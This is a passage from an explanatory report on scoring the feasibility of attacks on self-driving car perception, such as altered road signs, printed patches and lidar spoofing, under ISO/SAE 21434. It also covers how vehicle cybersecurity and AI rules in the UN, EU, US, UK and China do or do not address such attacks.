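| Window of opportunity | unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 |
| Equipment | standard 0, specialised 4, custom-built 7, several custom-built items 9 |

A total of 0 to 13 means high feasibility, 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low, and 25 or more very low. The factors don't include motive, so the rating describes only what an attacker could do.

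*Model-Free Stealthy Attack on Vehicle Systems* (2026) gives a worked example for an attacker who falsifies data on one channel inside a vehicle. The attacker needs up to a week (1), proficient skills (3), only public knowledge (0), a moderate opportunity (4) and a laptop (0). The total is 8 points, which rates as high feasibility. An attacker who relies on a model of the vehicle's control system would need expert skills (6), confidential design data (7) and up to a month (4). Those three factors alone total 17 points, compared with 4 for the first attacker. Black-box and white-box attacks on a detector differ in a similar way.

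The same method can be applied to attacks on perception. The ratings below are illustrative, and they assume that the attack does work on the car in question:

| Attack | Time | Expertise | Knowledge | Opportunity | Equipment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knocking over a sign | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1, high |
| Printed patch, first attacker | 17 | 6 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 24, low |
| Printed patch, copied from someone else | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1, high |
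| Roadside lidar spoofer, first attacker | 17 | 8 | 0 | 4 | 7 | 36, very low |
| Roadside lidar spoofer, rebuilt from a known design | 4 | 6 | 0 | 4 | 7 | 21, low |

Finding a patch pattern that transfers to an unknown detector could take an expert several months, but anyone who copies the pattern afterward needs only a printer. Copying a spoofing attack saves less work, because the copier still has to build the equipment and stand by the road with it.

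Small judgements can change these ratings a lot. If the first patch took one month instead of six, its total would fall from 24 to 11 and its rating would rise from low to high. If an engineer counted the second spoofer as specialised equipment, because its parts are on sale, its total would fall to 18 and its rating would rise to medium. Breier and Hou found the same problem with attacks on car electronics. One of their examples could receive any of the four ratings, depending on whether the attacker was the first to try it and how much access they had, so its risk value for a major impact could be anywhere from 1 to 4.

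They trace part of this to how much is publicly known. The first attacker may need weeks or months, while a follower needs only the published procedure and the same tools. Certification schemes for smart cards rate the two separately, but ISO/SAE 21434 doesn't. The gap is very large for a printed pattern, so a team that rates only the first attacker would badly underestimate the risk after someone publishes a working pattern.

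In a simpler method from the standard, the rating depends only on how the attacker reaches the target: high over a network, medium from nearby, low through local access, and very low if the attack needs physical access. It is unclear how to rate a sticker on a sign, because the attacker touches the sign but never the car, and the effect reaches the car as light. One analyst could call this physical and another nearby, which would put their ratings two levels apart.

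Breier and Hou also propose ignoring a sophisticated attack when a simpler one makes it irrelevant, which is close to a formal version of the objection that an attacker could just knock over the sign. On the five factors, knocking over a sign is at least as easy as any patch. But the comparison is fair only if both attacks cause the same harm, and a patched sign that misleads only machines may stay up much longer. A car's engineers applying the rule might also leave knocking over a sign off their list of attacks, because it compromises nothing inside the car.

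Single scores may not suit learned models anyway. Breier and Hou cite earlier work on machine learning in automated driving, in which Schröder and Breier measured the damage and the attacker's effort separately and concluded that one value can't express the effort.

### What vehicle rules require

ISO standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding. The main binding rule on vehicle cybersecurity is UN Regulation 155, adopted in 2020. In countries that apply it, a manufacturer needs a system for managing cybersecurity and a risk assessment of the vehicle to get a new type of car approved. The EU has required this for all new cars since July 2024.

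An annex to the regulation lists threats that the assessment must consider. As Breier and Hou note, these include manipulation of electronic hardware. One example in the annex is falsifying sensor readings, such as by using a magnet to interfere with a gearbox sensor. A laser that feeds false pulses to a lidar closely matches this example, but a sticker on a stop sign doesn't, because the camera records the sign accurately and the error arises in the learned model. Manufacturers must also consider any other relevant risk, so an approval authority could ask about stickers, though the text doesn't require it to.

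The regulation also requires manufacturers to monitor attacks and report to the approval authority at least once a year. If a carmaker has found a tampered sign, the authority may know about it even though the public doesn't.

UN Regulation 157, which covers Level 3 driving on motorways and similar roads, requires that cyberattacks not impair the system. Manufacturers demonstrate this by complying with Regulation 155, so whether the requirement covers stickers again depends on that regulation. The same UN forum scheduled a vote for June 2026 on a broader regulation for automated driving, built around a safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough. It could cover an altered sign more easily than a list of threats to electronics could.

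ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers the safety of AI in road vehicles, including inadequate outputs from AI components, systematic errors and random hardware faults. A detector that misses a sign with a pattern on it has produced an inadequate output. Engineers could therefore use ISO/PAS 8800 to examine the detector's weakness and ISO/SAE 21434 to consider who might exploit it. ISO/PAS 8800 is voluntary guidance, so manufacturers can sell cars without following it.

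The EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have measures against adversarial examples where appropriate, but vehicles that fall under the EU's type-approval rules are exempt from most of the Act, including that requirement. The European Commission has to take such requirements into account when it writes future vehicle rules, so they may eventually apply to cars.

The United States has no binding federal counterpart to Regulation 155. Manufacturers certify their own cars, and NHTSA can order a recall if it finds a safety defect. The agency's voluntary 2022 cybersecurity guidance asks manufacturers to consider altered road signs, blinded cameras, jammed or spoofed lidar and radar, and inputs that cause false detections in learned models. There is precedent for a recall before anyone is hurt. In 2015 Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles after two researchers took remote control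 of a Jeep, although no criminal was known to have done so. A printed pattern that reliably made one car model run stop signs might count as a defect by similar reasoning, but nobody has tested that.

California has required companies seeking permits for driverless cars to certify that the vehicles meet industry standards for resisting cyberattacks, intrusions and false control commands. It is debatable whether a fake road sign counts as a false control command.

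Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets the goal that automated cars should be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. This avoids the argument about definitions, because a careful human would stop at a sign with stickers on it, and a car that doesn't has fallen short, whoever put the stickers there. The government planned to have the full system operating in the second half of 2027. Its practical effect will depend on what evidence the authorities ask for.

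China's mandatory cybersecurity standard, GB 44495-2024, has applied to new vehicle types since January 2026. Like Regulation 155, it requires a management system, and it adds technical requirements for external connections, communications, software updates and data. An altered road sign does not clearly fall under any of these four categories.

### Hazards that fall between two teams

At a carmaker, safety engineers usually handle accidental failures and security engineers handle attacks. Research is split in a similar way. *SoK: Security of the Image Processing Pipeline in Autonomous Vehicles* (Kühr, Hamad and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 42 papers on the security of camera systems and 35 on their robustness, and found that researchers in the two fields work in parallel without much awareness of each other. It used ISO 21434 to rate the attacks, partly because the papers' assumptions about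 the attacker vary so much.

When separate teams assess safety and security, they can overlook a hazard such as flashing lights. The safety team might accept the risk because cars rarely meet a parked ambulance at night. The security team might accept it because setting up emergency lamps beside a road seems an unlikely crime. Both could be right about the risk they assessed, while nobody asks whether the detector should fail in this way. The teams could avoid this problem by sharing a list of scenes that defeat the detector, with separate estimates of how often each occurs by chance and how often attackers create it.

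It is harder to classify cases where one person uses traffic cones to stop a robotaxi at will. The detector works correctly, no one breaks into the software, and the car obeys a sensible rule, so a security team may not see an attack and a safety team may not see a malfunction.

Neither team is responsible for the sign itself. Kühr and colleagues found no research devoted purely to physical defences, such as signs that are harder to alter. A road authority could inspect signs more often or act on reports from passing cars, but vehicle approval rules bind carmakers, not road authorities. The authority also may not know that some vehicles no longer recognise a sign correctly, because its inspectors can still read it.
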